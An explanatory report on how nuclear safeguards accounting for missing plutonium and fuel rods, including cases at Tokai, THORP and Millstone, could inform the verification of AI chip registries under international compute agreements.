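# Lost, Failed and Unreconciled AI Chips: A Compute Counterpart to Material Unaccounted For

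## What is material unaccounted for, and when does it raise an alarm?

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is a term from nuclear inspection for the difference between the amount of uranium or plutonium in a plant's books and the amount measured in the plant itself. Inspectors have a statistical test for deciding when that difference is too large to blame on imperfect instruments. A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the specialised processors that carry out the arithmetic in AI systems. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would limit the computing power available for building these systems by registering the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the register with the machines in the racks.

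The registry and the inspectors' count would eventually disagree. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,940. The missing sixty may have failed and been scrapped, or a clerk may have entered one delivery twice. Somebody may also have moved them to an undeclared building, which is what the agreement is meant to detect. The agreement would have to set in advance how large a gap is tolerable and who must explain it. No such agreement is in force, so nobody has experience of missing chips under a treaty, but there is about half a century of experience with missing plutonium.

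A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single sum or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part, and researchers measure the size of an AI training run by the total FLOP it took. Hardware is counted in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for 30 days would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the sixty missing ones about 1.6 × 10^23. The conversion depends a little on how speed is measured, since a chip can be fast at arithmetic but slow at fetching data from memory.

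### The balance equation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants under agreements with the states that host them, a system that goes by the name of safeguards. The IAEA (2022) issued the current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* to replace one from 2001. There the IAEA defines MUF as "the difference between book inventory and physical inventory". Written out, that is:

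MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − closing inventory

The bracket is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The last term is the physical inventory, the amount that staff find and inspectors verify. A store that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg should hold 550 kg. If the staff find 547 kg, MUF is 3 kg.

Each period's closing inventory is the next period's opening inventory, so a mistake in one stocktaking affects MUF for both periods. If the staff overlook a container holding 2 kg in December, MUF is 2 kg too high for that year and, once somebody finds the container, 2 kg too low for the following year. The IAEA treats a negative MUF as an apparent gain of material. It also adds up MUF over successive periods, and such errors cancel in the running total.

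An equation like this needs a boundary, because material counts as a receipt only when it crosses one. Inspectors draw the boundary around a material balance area, a part of a plant where they can measure everything that goes in or out. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, usually has several. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) describes a typical split, in which one area can cover the arrival, storage and chopping of spent fuel, and a second the chemical process.

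The "removals" term covers more than shipments. The IAEA's reporting codes also let a state record waste that it has measured and discarded, and "other loss", for which the glossary gives accidents and theft as examples. A theft that the operator discovers and reports is therefore a removal. It lowers the book inventory and doesn't add to MUF, which includes only unexplained differences.

An operator who has diverted 5 kg of material can make the books balance by reporting 5 kg of extra waste. The IAEA calls entries that could be used this way MUF tuners. Inspectors have to verify the waste entries for the balance to be useful in detecting diversion. The same would apply to a data centre's report that it had scrapped sixty chips.

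### Counting items and weighing bulk material

Nuclear accountants can count material that comes as separate, identifiable objects, such as the sealed fuel assemblies in a reactor's storage pond. This is called item accounting. Staff have to weigh or sample loose material, such as powder in a glovebox or plutonium dissolved in a tank of acid, and this is called bulk accounting.

The IAEA expects MUF to be zero in an item area, so any other figure points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that somebody should investigate. In a bulk area it expects a non-zero MUF. This rule has been stable. The US Department of Energy's reference page *Material Unaccounted for* gives it in nearly the same words, taken from the 2001 glossary.

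Measurement error is the main reason for the difference. Shoman (2024) writes in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for a nuclear accounting program from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, that "No measurement, except counting, is completely accurate". Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, list several other causes: powder that sticks in the cracks and pores of equipment, scrap in forms that are hard to measure, faulty estimates, incompetence, diversion and theft. Some of the stuck powder builds up until somebody takes the equipment apart and cleans it.

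AI chips are items that can be counted and identified by the serial numbers on their boards. The IAEA applies its statistical evaluation of MUF only to bulk areas, so a strict reading of nuclear practice implies that the gap for chips should be zero and every missing unit needs an explanation. Unlike fuel assemblies, however, chips fail and travel for repair in large numbers, and they are tracked in databases that people fill in by hand. The question for a chip agreement is therefore whether chips have some ordinary, innocent gap comparable to the one that measurement error causes at a plutonium plant.

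Even an exact count can fail to reveal missing material. The concealment methods in the IAEA's glossary include replacing a missing item with a dummy, such as a fake fuel assembly, and borrowing material from a neighbouring plant during an inspection, so that inspectors count the same stock twice. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at the same time to detect such borrowing. A data centre operator could similarly leave a weaker chip in a server under the label of a stronger one, or truck in a few racks from another site the night before an inspection. Checking the identity of each item, rather than only the total, catches both methods.

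### Where sigma MUF comes from

For bulk material, inspectors need to know how large a MUF would arise from measurement error alone. They call the standard deviation of the resulting error in MUF sigma MUF. Shoman sets out the usual model, in which every reading equals the true value multiplied by (1 + r + s). The term r is a random error, which changes each time somebody repeats the measurement, and s is a systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated scale, which stays the same until somebody recalibrates.

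Systematic errors matter much more than random ones when a plant handles many batches. Consider a hypothetical plant that receives 8,000 kg of plutonium in 400 batches of 20 kg. If each weighing has a random error of 1%, each batch is off by about 0.2 kg, but some read high and others low, so the errors largely cancel. Over 400 batches they add up to 0.2 × √400, or 4 kg. If the scale instead has a systematic error of 1%, every batch is off in the same direction, and the total is off by 80 kg. Weighing everything again on the same scale would reduce the random error but not the systematic one.

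Sigma MUF combines the errors of all the terms in the balance equation. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, an online guide to the same program, gives the derivation. Each total of receipts or removals contributes a variance (the square of a standard deviation) equal to the amount squared times the sum of the two squared error rates. Sigma MUF is the square root of the sum of all the variances.

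Staff usually measure both inventories with the same instruments, so part of the systematic error cancels and the calculation needs a correction for this. If a scale reads 1% high in both January and December, the measured change over the year is still about right. With 500 kg in stock on both dates, and 1% each of random and systematic error, the inventories would contribute 10 kg to sigma MUF without the correction and about 7 kg with it.

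The IAEA keeps a table of the uncertainty it expects when a plant closes its material balance. The standard deviation, as a share of the material involved, is 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% for a plant that makes plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, and 25% for a separate waste store. The agency drew up these figures in the 1970s from operating experience.

### The alarm threshold and the 3.29-sigma result

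The test starts from the assumption that nothing is missing. MUF is then pure measurement error and follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero, with standard deviation sigma MUF. The inspector picks a threshold and treats any MUF above it as an alarm. A test for loss can be one-sided, because a surplus of plutonium needs explaining but does not suggest that anyone has taken some.

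An alarm set at 1.645 sigma MUF will go off in 5% of the periods in which nobody took anything, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. The IAEA defines this false-alarm probability as the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when no diversion has occurred.

Now suppose that somebody did take some. The curve keeps its width and moves up by the amount taken. If that amount happens to equal the threshold, the curve sits exactly astride it, and the alarm sounds half the time. This surprises people who expect a loss at the threshold to be a loss the test will catch. To raise the detection probability to 95%, all but the lowest 5% of the shifted curve has to lie above the threshold, so its centre must be a further 1.645 standard deviations up:

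detectable loss = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma

Lowering the threshold catches smaller losses and sets off more false alarms. The only way to improve both at once is to shrink sigma.

How good the result is depends on how much material matters. The IAEA's measure of this is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could build a bomb. That is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The figure allows for material wasted in processing, so it is not the same as a critical mass. It is based on the physics and engineering of weapons, not on what accountants can measure.

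Put the two together for a large reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year with 1% uncertainty. Sigma MUF is 80 kg and the alarm threshold is about 132 kg. The loss that the plant can detect with 95% probability is 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. Smaller losses do much worse:

| Plutonium actually taken in the year | In significant quantities | Chance that the alarm sounds |
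|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% (false alarm) |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

In the second row, taking enough plutonium for a bomb raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. A diverter at such a plant would not need to falsify anything. The records would show the shortfall, and the diverter would rely on sigma being large enough to keep it from raising an alarm. The IAEA calls this method diversion into MUF. To detect the loss of a single significant quantity with 95% probability, the plant would need a sigma of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput.

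### Miller's estimate

MIT physicist Marvin Miller made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group, and Lyman (2005) revisited it in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*. For the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, Miller assumed the IAEA's 1% and an annual inventory, and calculated 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

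The 246 kg figure is a little below the example's 263 kg only because it implies a lower throughput, about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. Japan's electricity companies give a still lower figure of 6.6 tonnes at full capacity, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2023), which would make the detectable loss 217 kg, or 27 significant quantities. At all of these throughputs, the detectable loss is far larger than the goal of one significant quantity.

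Lyman explains the 246 kg as the amount a diversion would have to exceed before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that the shortfall was not measurement error. This confuses the alarm threshold with the loss that inspectors can reliably detect. A recorded MUF of 123 kg, half that amount, would already trigger the 5% alarm, while 246 kg is the true loss that would trigger it 95% of the time. Anyone using the method for another purpose needs to keep the two figures separate, because inspectors use the first to decide when to act and the second to judge what they are likely to miss.

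A more serious question about Miller's estimate is whether the 1% still holds. Kuperman and colleagues note that the IAEA used the same value in 1990 and 2001, which they read as a lack of progress. The value also appears in the 2022 glossary, and *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?* (Jones 2020) uses about 1% as well. But an unrevised benchmark from the 1970s is weak evidence about today's best instruments, and a well-run plant may do better, though it would have to do about thirty times better to change the conclusion.

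Plants can also close the balance more often. The 3.29 formula uses the material that passes through between two inventories, so a weekly balance at the example plant would cover about 154 kg. With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, the detectable loss would be about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. Miller also did the weekly calculation and found that a weekly balance would catch an abrupt diversion of 8 kg. But Kuperman and colleagues note that taking the inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator would have to estimate the material inside the pipes while the plant runs. Frequent balances also don't help against somebody who takes a little at a time. Sandia National Laboratories cite a result by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech that, for a slow loss over a fixed period, a single balance over the whole period has the best chance of detection.

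### Guidelines and requirements

The standard text for safeguards agreements, from 1972, commits the IAEA to "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" without putting a number on either phrase. The 95% and 5% figures come from an outside panel, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, which in 1977 recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%.

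Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, records that the group described those numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, "not as requirements", and that the agency accepted them on those terms. A plant therefore does not breach any requirement just because the IAEA cannot detect the loss of 8 kg there. When it became clear that large plants could not meet the goal, the IAEA adopted a weaker one, the accountancy verification goal. This was based on each plant's 3.29-sigma figure, so inspectors tried to detect only losses large enough for the plant's instruments to detect. Lyman found no mention of the weaker goal in the agency's 1991 criteria or its 2001 glossary, and suspects the agency dropped it to hide an embarrassing number, though others saw a tightening of standards.

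Miller nevertheless thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance criteria, because a safeguards system loses credibility if it cannot meet its own aims. Kuperman and colleagues complain more sharply that the IAEA lowered its standard to fit its instruments. In the agency's defence, a goal of one significant quantity at a plant with a sigma of 80 kg would produce either constant alarms or a pretence of meeting the goal, and inspectors also use seals and cameras, which the balance equation ignores. Still, the critics are right that the softer goal had no connection to weapons, since thirty bombs' worth of plutonium was acceptable only because nobody could measure any better.

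Cochran also thinks the significant quantity is too large. In an earlier report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, Cochran and colleagues argued that a competent weapon-maker needs far less than 8 kg, and that the IAEA should cut its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current values. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, the example plant's detectable loss would be 263 significant quantities, eight times as many as before, even though its accounting would be just as accurate.

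The current glossary keeps the significant quantities but is more flexible about probabilities. The IAEA now sets the detection probability separately for each state, according to the routes that state could take to a weapon. The glossary describes the false-alarm probability as generally small and gives 1% as its example, rather than 5%. A 1% false-alarm probability raises the one-sided alarm threshold to 2.33 sigma, so a loss must reach 3.97 sigma to be detected with 95% probability. At the example plant, that is about 318 kg, or 40 significant quantities.

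The case for such a strict setting is practical. An inspectorate that closes 20 balances a year with a 5% false-alarm probability will average one false alarm a year, and has about a 36% chance of a year without any. Each false alarm interrupts a plant and puts a government under suspicion. Kuperman and colleagues add that where alarms are frequent, operators have learned to ignore them or switch the system off. Lyman argues instead that people might reasonably accept more false alarms over plutonium, because they have accepted intrusive airport screening since the attacks of September 2001. But an alarm at a reprocessing plant takes longer to resolve than the minutes an airport needs to clear a passenger.

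An alarm shows only that measurement error is an unlikely explanation. It does not show whether the cause was theft, a leak or a bad calibration, or who took any stolen material. For most states, the IAEA's definition of diversion covers the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown" as well as for weapons, so inspectors do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. They ask the operator and the state for an explanation. If the answers are inadequate, the agency may carry out a special inspection, with access to places that routine visits do not cover. Some of these inquiries have taken years.

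## What turned out to be behind real nuclear shortfalls?

One of the longest inquiries concerned a reprocessing plant at Tokai, in Japan. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. That is nearly 26 significant quantities. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the government denied anybody had smuggled plutonium out. By April the government had accounted for 147 kg of the gap.

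### Plutonium that never left the plant

Strictly speaking, the 206 kg was a shipper-receiver difference, the gap between what a sender declares and what the recipient measures. A power station can't weigh the plutonium inside its spent fuel, so it estimates the amount with a computer model of the reactor. Staff at Tokai first measured the plutonium after chopping up the fuel, dissolving it in acid and running the liquid into a measuring tank. Any plutonium that didn't reach the tank counted as missing, and so did any overestimate by the model.

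*核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on the plant's accounting by Japan's science ministry, MEXT, breaks down the shortfall. The largest part, 106 kg, had gone into the liquid waste. Filters upstream of the measuring tank caught undissolved sludge, and when staff washed the filters, the sludge went straight to the waste tanks. A working group of the government, the IAEA and the operator found 94 kg of plutonium in those tanks and another 17 kg in waste that the plant had already turned into glass. The group subtracted about 4 kg that had gone through the measuring tank in the normal way.

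Another 29 kg had decayed. One form of plutonium turns into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so spent fuel loses some plutonium while it waits in storage. The plant's accounts had allowed for this decay since 1994, but nobody had corrected the earlier years. The last 12 kg was stuck to the chopped-up metal tubes that had held the fuel. The operator measured it with a neutron detector developed jointly with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

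That left 59 kg, or 0.9% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. The ministry considered this reasonable given the errors in the measurements and the reactor model, and the IAEA agreed. The gap is close to the IAEA's 1% benchmark for reprocessing plants, but it is also more than seven significant quantities, and nobody has located the plutonium. It is "explained" only in the sense that errors of a normal size could have produced it.

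Lyman doubts the precision of the other figures too, because plutonium in waste and on metal tubes is hard to measure. The complaint is fair, but the true gap could be smaller than 59 kg as well as larger. The ministry's conclusion that nobody had diverted plutonium also relied on inspections, surveillance and checks of the plant's design.

The inquiry was slow. IAEA inspectors had been visiting Tokai since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on sampling the waste tanks until 1996, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The results reached the Japanese authorities in 1998 and differed from the operator's declarations. Better methods of preparing and analysing samples followed while the plant was shut, and the corrected accounts came out five years after the results. In its own report, the ministry expresses regret at the delay.

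Japan's published accounts became more detailed after this, but not immediately clearer. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, examined the 2004 figures, which had a new line for plutonium that had left the inventory through "internal processes". It listed 4 kg at the reprocessing plant and 9 kg at a fuel plant. The line combined transfers to waste with material unaccounted for, so outsiders could not tell how much was unexplained until a member of parliament asked. The latest annual report, by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), lists the plutonium that Japan recovered, moved into fuel fabrication and loaded into reactors in 2025.

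The second Tokai case involved powder at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF), which made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator noticed an unusual amount of powder sticking to the equipment. The operator worked with Los Alamos on a detector that could measure the powder in place, with an uncertainty of about 15%.

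By 1994 PFPF's MUF had reached about 69 kg. An uncertainty of 15% on that amount is about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the detector's measurements were too uncertain to prove it to the IAEA's standard. The IAEA therefore asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, take the powder out and measure it properly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public in 1994.

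Officials then admitted that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as dust in 17 gloveboxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). A spokesman for the operator said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line". That is a little hard to reconcile with the fact that the operator had built a detector to measure it. The operator shut the plant, spent $100 million to remove and clean the old gloveboxes and install new ones, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg. That was a big improvement, but the remaining MUF could still have exceeded one significant quantity.

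Some material was too damp or contaminated to measure accurately. Press reports in the mid-1990s put the plutonium in Tokai's old fuel scrap at 100 to 150 kg. Lyman gives measurement errors of 10 to 50% for the damp or contaminated part, compared with the 4% the IAEA considered acceptable. If all 150 kg had a 10% error, the standard deviation would be 15 kg and the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 49 kg, or six significant quantities. The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap so that chemists could take representative samples. The two sides did not agree on a five-year programme until 1998.

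The largest known plutonium gap is American. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of the government's plutonium, which reported cumulative "inventory differences" (the American term for MUF) of 2.8 tonnes, out of about 111 tonnes made or acquired. An update covering the years to 2009 lowered the figure to 2.4 tonnes, or 300 significant quantities. The department's list of causes resembles the Japanese one, with residue in equipment, poor measurements of waste, spills and recording errors. These causes are plausible, but the list does not account for each kilogram.

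### The leak at THORP

In February 2005 an audit of the Sellafield nuclear site in northwest England showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The UK Atomic Energy Authority described the figure as "within international standards" and saw no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. The company that ran the site called the accounting system at its Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) the most advanced in the world. Two months after the audit, the company found a large leak at THORP. Lyman does not attribute the 29.6 kg to the leak, but the leak weakened the company's credibility.

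On 20 April 2005, a camera inspection of a sealed cell at THORP found about 83 cubic metres of dissolved spent fuel on the floor. A pipe feeding one of the plant's two measuring tanks had snapped. Lyman puts the plutonium in the liquid at 190 kg, while Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* gives about 160 kg. Either figure is at least 20 significant quantities. The leak had begun by late August 2004 and lasted about eight months.

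THORP's accountants had seen signs of the leak. The plant processed fuel in batches lasting weeks or months, and after each batch they compared the uranium and plutonium in the fuel with the amount that had reached the measuring tanks. The difference normally stayed within 0.45%. Nuclear Engineering International, drawing on the operator's inquiry, reports a difference of 0.59% around August 2004, which caused little concern. On 17 March 2005 the accountants noted a difference of 3% for the next batch. An independent check confirmed it, but the staff suspected a mistake in the complicated calculation, and the plant kept running. Two more results, of 3.9% and 9%, arrived on 13 and 14 April. Somebody then requested a camera inspection for the weekend, but operations managers did not know the reason for it and postponed it until Monday.

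There were other warnings. A level gauge in the cell, known to be erratic, had raised more than 100 alarms over eight months. On 28 August 2004 the laboratory found a high concentration of uranium in a sample from the cell floor. A computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result for somebody to type in, but nobody did until the company had discovered the leak.

Staff at THORP commonly explained the shortfall as a paperwork error. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that staff at all levels believed this because they thought a modern plant with welded pipes could not lose so much material. The operator accepted the explanation without checking it, whereas inspectors at Tokai and PFPF had rightly waited until they could check an innocent explanation before accepting it. The explanation at THORP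 was wrong, although the true one was also innocent.

Lyman credits the accounting with the first recognised indication of the leak, ahead of the safety instruments, but it took 34 days to get from a 3% discrepancy to a camera picture of the leak. Euratom, the European inspectorate, had access to the plant's data and ran its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that it noticed any sooner.

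The accounting also helped cause the leak. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, explain that the measuring tanks hung from the ceiling so that staff could weigh them. From 1996 operators stirred the tanks for longer, and when they were only partly full, to see whether this made the plutonium measurements more accurate. The tanks swung more than the designers had intended, and after years of this the pipe cracked.

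None of the liquid escaped the building, and the operator had pumped it back into tanks by June 2005. Fines totalled £500,000, plus more than £67,000 in costs, according to Modern Power Systems' *HSE publishes Thorp report*.

### Two fuel rods and two fragments

The nuclear cases most similar to missing chips come from American power stations that lost fuel rods. A fuel rod is a thin metal tube filled with uranium pellets, and a fuel assembly contains dozens or hundreds of rods. Operators normally track whole assemblies, so problems arise when someone takes an assembly apart and has to track a loose rod.

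Staff at Millstone, a power station in Connecticut, dismantled a fuel assembly in 1972. When they put it back together in 1974, they left out two damaged rods, which they stored in a container in the spent fuel pool. *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2002), a letter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that somebody accidentally left the rods off the map of the pool when revising it in 1980.

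The annual inventories then found nothing wrong for 20 years because staff checked the pool against records that no longer listed the rods. MUF was zero even though two highly radioactive rods, each about 13 feet long, were missing.

In June 2000 engineers compared the current records with older ones and found the discrepancy, which they first took for a record-keeping problem. By 12 September a search had failed, and the managers knew enough to conclude that the rods were missing. Federal rules gave them 30 days to telephone the NRC, but they first told it informally on 16 November and reported formally on 14 December. The NRC investigated and found no sign that anyone had delayed on purpose.

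Nuclear Engineering International reported that the station's owner, Northeast Utilities, spent $9 million on an investigation that narrowed the rods' location to four possibilities. The most likely explanation is that workers mistook the rods for reactor instruments of a similar size and shape in 1979, cut them up, and later shipped the pieces out with low-level waste. The NRC broadly agreed and found no evidence of theft.

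Nobody ever found the rods. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, records that the utility settled on a waste site at Barnwell, South Carolina, as their location. But when Greeves (2004) closed the case for the NRC, both Barnwell and a site at Hanford, Washington, were still possible. The NRC had calculated that the rods would pose minimal risk at either site, so it saw no reason to dig for them.

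The fine was $288,000, and the search had cost about 30 times as much. The NRC tripled its standard $96,000 fine because no power reactor had lost highly radioactive fuel before. Dominion, which had bought the station by then, announced that it would not contest the fine and that Northeast Utilities would reimburse the company (Dominion 2002).

Because of Millstone, the NRC told its resident inspectors to check the loose fuel at every plant. In March 2004 the inspectors at Vermont Yankee asked about two fragments of fuel rod, about as thick as a pencil and roughly 9 and 17 inches long. According to the plant's records, they were in a container on the bottom of the pool. Staff put a small camera inside and found neither fragment.

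A robotic search of the pool failed to find the fragments. Records at General Electric, a supplier, showed that it had once sent the plant a special container that could hold them, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but the plant had no record of receiving it. The search team then went back through video of the pool, spotted the container and found both fragments inside on 13 July 2004.

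The fragments had been in the wrong place since about January 1980, according to NRC's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (2005). The NRC considered a fine because the error had lasted more than 24 years. It decided against one because the fragments had never left the pool and the operator had investigated thoroughly. The operator still spent several million dollars on the search and reviewing its procedures.

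Both plants had carried out inventories every year, but GAO found that the rules required an inventory without defining it. Some plants compared serial numbers, one checked only the material that had moved since the last audit, and another reviewed the paperwork without opening the storage container. The NRC had stopped routine inspections of this accounting in 1988 because it considered spent fuel too heavy and too radioactive to steal.

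GAO also describes gaps that would be hard to close however much a plant spent. At Humboldt Bay in California, a 1968 record listed three pieces of fuel rod as being in the pool, but shipping records indicated that the whole assembly had left in 1969. The plant searched the pool but had not conclusively identified the pieces, and its inquiry was still open when GAO reported.

None of these inquiries used statistics. At Vermont Yankee, a federal inspection began because two small fragments were not where they should have been. Nobody calculated a sigma or set an alarm threshold for them.

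### Causes, delays and open cases

Clerical errors and unrecorded waste often occur together, because an item is thrown away and nobody updates the inventory. The time needed to resolve these cases varied greatly.

| Shortfall | Cause | From first known sign to explanation | Where the material was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai, 206 kg of plutonium | Unrecorded waste (118 kg), uncorrected decay (29 kg), probable measurement and model error (59 kg) | At least 5 years, to 2003 | Mostly in waste; 59 kg not located |
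| PFPF, about 69 kg of plutonium | Residue in equipment | About 8 years, to 1996 | In gloveboxes; under 10 kg not located |
| THORP, 160–190 kg of plutonium | Leak, which staff took for a clerical error | About 8 months, to April 2005 | On the floor of a sealed cell |
| Millstone, two rods | Clerical error, then probably unrecorded waste | Nearly 4 years, to 2004 | Never found |
| Vermont Yankee, two fragments | Clerical error | 4 months, to July 2004 | Elsewhere in the pool |

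Honest operators took years to explain shortfalls because they had to develop instruments, dismantle radioactive equipment, or reconstruct what workers had done two decades earlier. Some also made things worse by resisting inspectors or reporting late. A long delay is therefore weak evidence of diversion, though a government with something to hide would also want one.

The table contains no thefts, but that is weak evidence about how often theft happens. Anyone who diverted material and falsified the records well enough would have left no shortfall to investigate. Innocent cases are also easier to close, because the operator can eventually produce the missing material.

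In the mid-1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission could not account for roughly 100 kg of highly enriched uranium at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, owned by the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC). Some American intelligence officials came to believe that the uranium had gone to Israel. Others thought that poor accounting, waste and residue in the plant could explain the loss. Both explanations still have defenders, and the plant's old records are too poor to settle the matter.

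The NRC tries to catch losses of radioactive sources, the small sealed capsules used in medicine and industry, while people still remember what happened. The 30-day rule that Millstone broke applies to these sources above a threshold amount, and larger losses require an immediate call. The NRC also runs the National Source Tracking System, a registry of individual sources in the two most dangerous categories. Companies and hospitals must report each transfer, receipt or disposal by the end of the next working day and check the registry against their own stock once a year. The rules do not set a percentage of sources that a hospital may lose without reporting it.

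## What would count as an unreconciled chip, and how many would record errors alone produce?

A registry of AI chips could work much like the NRC's registry of radioactive sources. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and then install security cameras so that declared chips don't leave unnoticed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call for a global registry and a chain of custody, a record of who has held each chip on its way from the factory.

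### The balance equation for chips

For a data centre, the nuclear balance equation becomes:

book inventory = opening stock + deliveries + replacements − transfers − returns for repair − certified destruction

gap = book inventory − chips found

Deliveries are new chips and chips arriving from other sites. Replacements are chips that a maker sends in exchange for faulty ones. A replacement usually has a different serial number from the chip it replaces, so each exchange needs two entries. The rule is stricter for some American weapons. Damaged launch units for the Javelin anti-tank missile go from Ukraine to American contractors for repair. The US State Department must approve such a transfer in writing beforehand, according to the US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025).

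Plutonium accounting compares two totals, but chips have serial numbers, so an inspector can compare the list of recorded chips with the list of chips found on site. This identifies both recorded chips that nobody can find and chips on site that are not in the records. If a site has 100 of each, the totals are equal even though 200 chips don't match the records.

Extra chips matter too. A surplus of plutonium is usually a measurement error, but an unregistered chip is computing power that inspectors did not know about. Under a limit on computing power, it might be a breach even if every registered chip is in its place.

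At the end of the year, the missing serial numbers should move to a separate list that stays open until someone explains each one. Otherwise the next year's books, which start from the chips found, will balance and staff will forget the missing chips, as the staff at Millstone forgot two fuel rods that no longer appeared on their map.

### A ledger for 100,000 chips

The following ledger is an illustration with invented figures. It covers one year at a large data centre.

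| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 96,000 |
| Deliveries | + 8,000 |
| Replacements | + 1,900 |
| Transfers to other sites | − 3,700 |
| Returns for repair | − 2,000 |
| Certified destruction | − 200 |
| **Book inventory** | **100,000** |

Inspectors scan the site and find 99,700 of the serial numbers on the list, plus 90 that are not on it. A count alone would give 99,790 chips and a gap of 210. Comparing serial numbers shows that 300 chips are missing and 90 are surplus. The operator and the inspectors then spend a few weeks looking for the 300.

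| Result | Chips | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Found late | 220 | 130 were in a spares store across the road, 64 were on a truck to another site, and 26 were in the racks under serial numbers that a clerk had mistyped |
| Documented losses | 50 | The operator had shredded 42 and kept the certificates but not updated the books; a fire had destroyed 8, and inspectors saw the remains |
| Unreconciled | 30 | Nobody found the chips or any evidence of what became of them |

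The 26 mistyped serial numbers also explain 26 of the 90 surplus chips. Head office had recorded another 56, in seven servers, at the wrong site. Nobody had recorded the last eight, which came in a single server.

The result depends on the quality of the paperwork as well as on what happened to the chips. If the operator had thrown away the shredding certificates, the same site would have 72 unreconciled chips instead of 30, even though no more chips had been diverted.

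The count also depends on when the inspectors stop looking. The number of missing chips was 300 on the first day and 30 a few weeks later. An agreement would need to set a deadline late enough for inspectors to resolve ordinary clerical mistakes, but early enough that a diverter doesn't have time to invent an explanation. The inspectors shouldn't subtract the eight unregistered chips from the 30 missing ones to get a gap of 22, because the eight are not the ones that disappeared.

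### Why chips are hard to count

An H100 in a large data centre usually sits on its own board, which has a printed serial number. Eight of these boards plug into a larger one inside a server with its own serial number. The servers stand in racks. The chip also has an identifier that software can read. Newer systems, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, can arrive as a whole rack, in this case with 72 AI chips in 18 trays. The sales invoice may therefore list racks while the asset database lists servers and the repair desk lists boards.

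Whether the register lists servers or individual boards affects what inspectors can detect. If it lists only servers, somebody could remove one of a server's eight boards without causing a gap. If it lists the boards in each server, staff have to update it after repairs. When a technician takes a working board out of one server to replace a dead one in another, the records of both servers become wrong, even though nothing has left the building. A register could avoid this by listing all the boards at a site without recording which server each is in, but inspectors who opened a random server would then have no list of the boards that belonged there.

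The error rate changes with the level too. If one board in a thousand has a wrong record, about eight servers in a thousand have at least one wrong board record, because each server holds eight boards. At a site with 12,500 servers, that is about 100.

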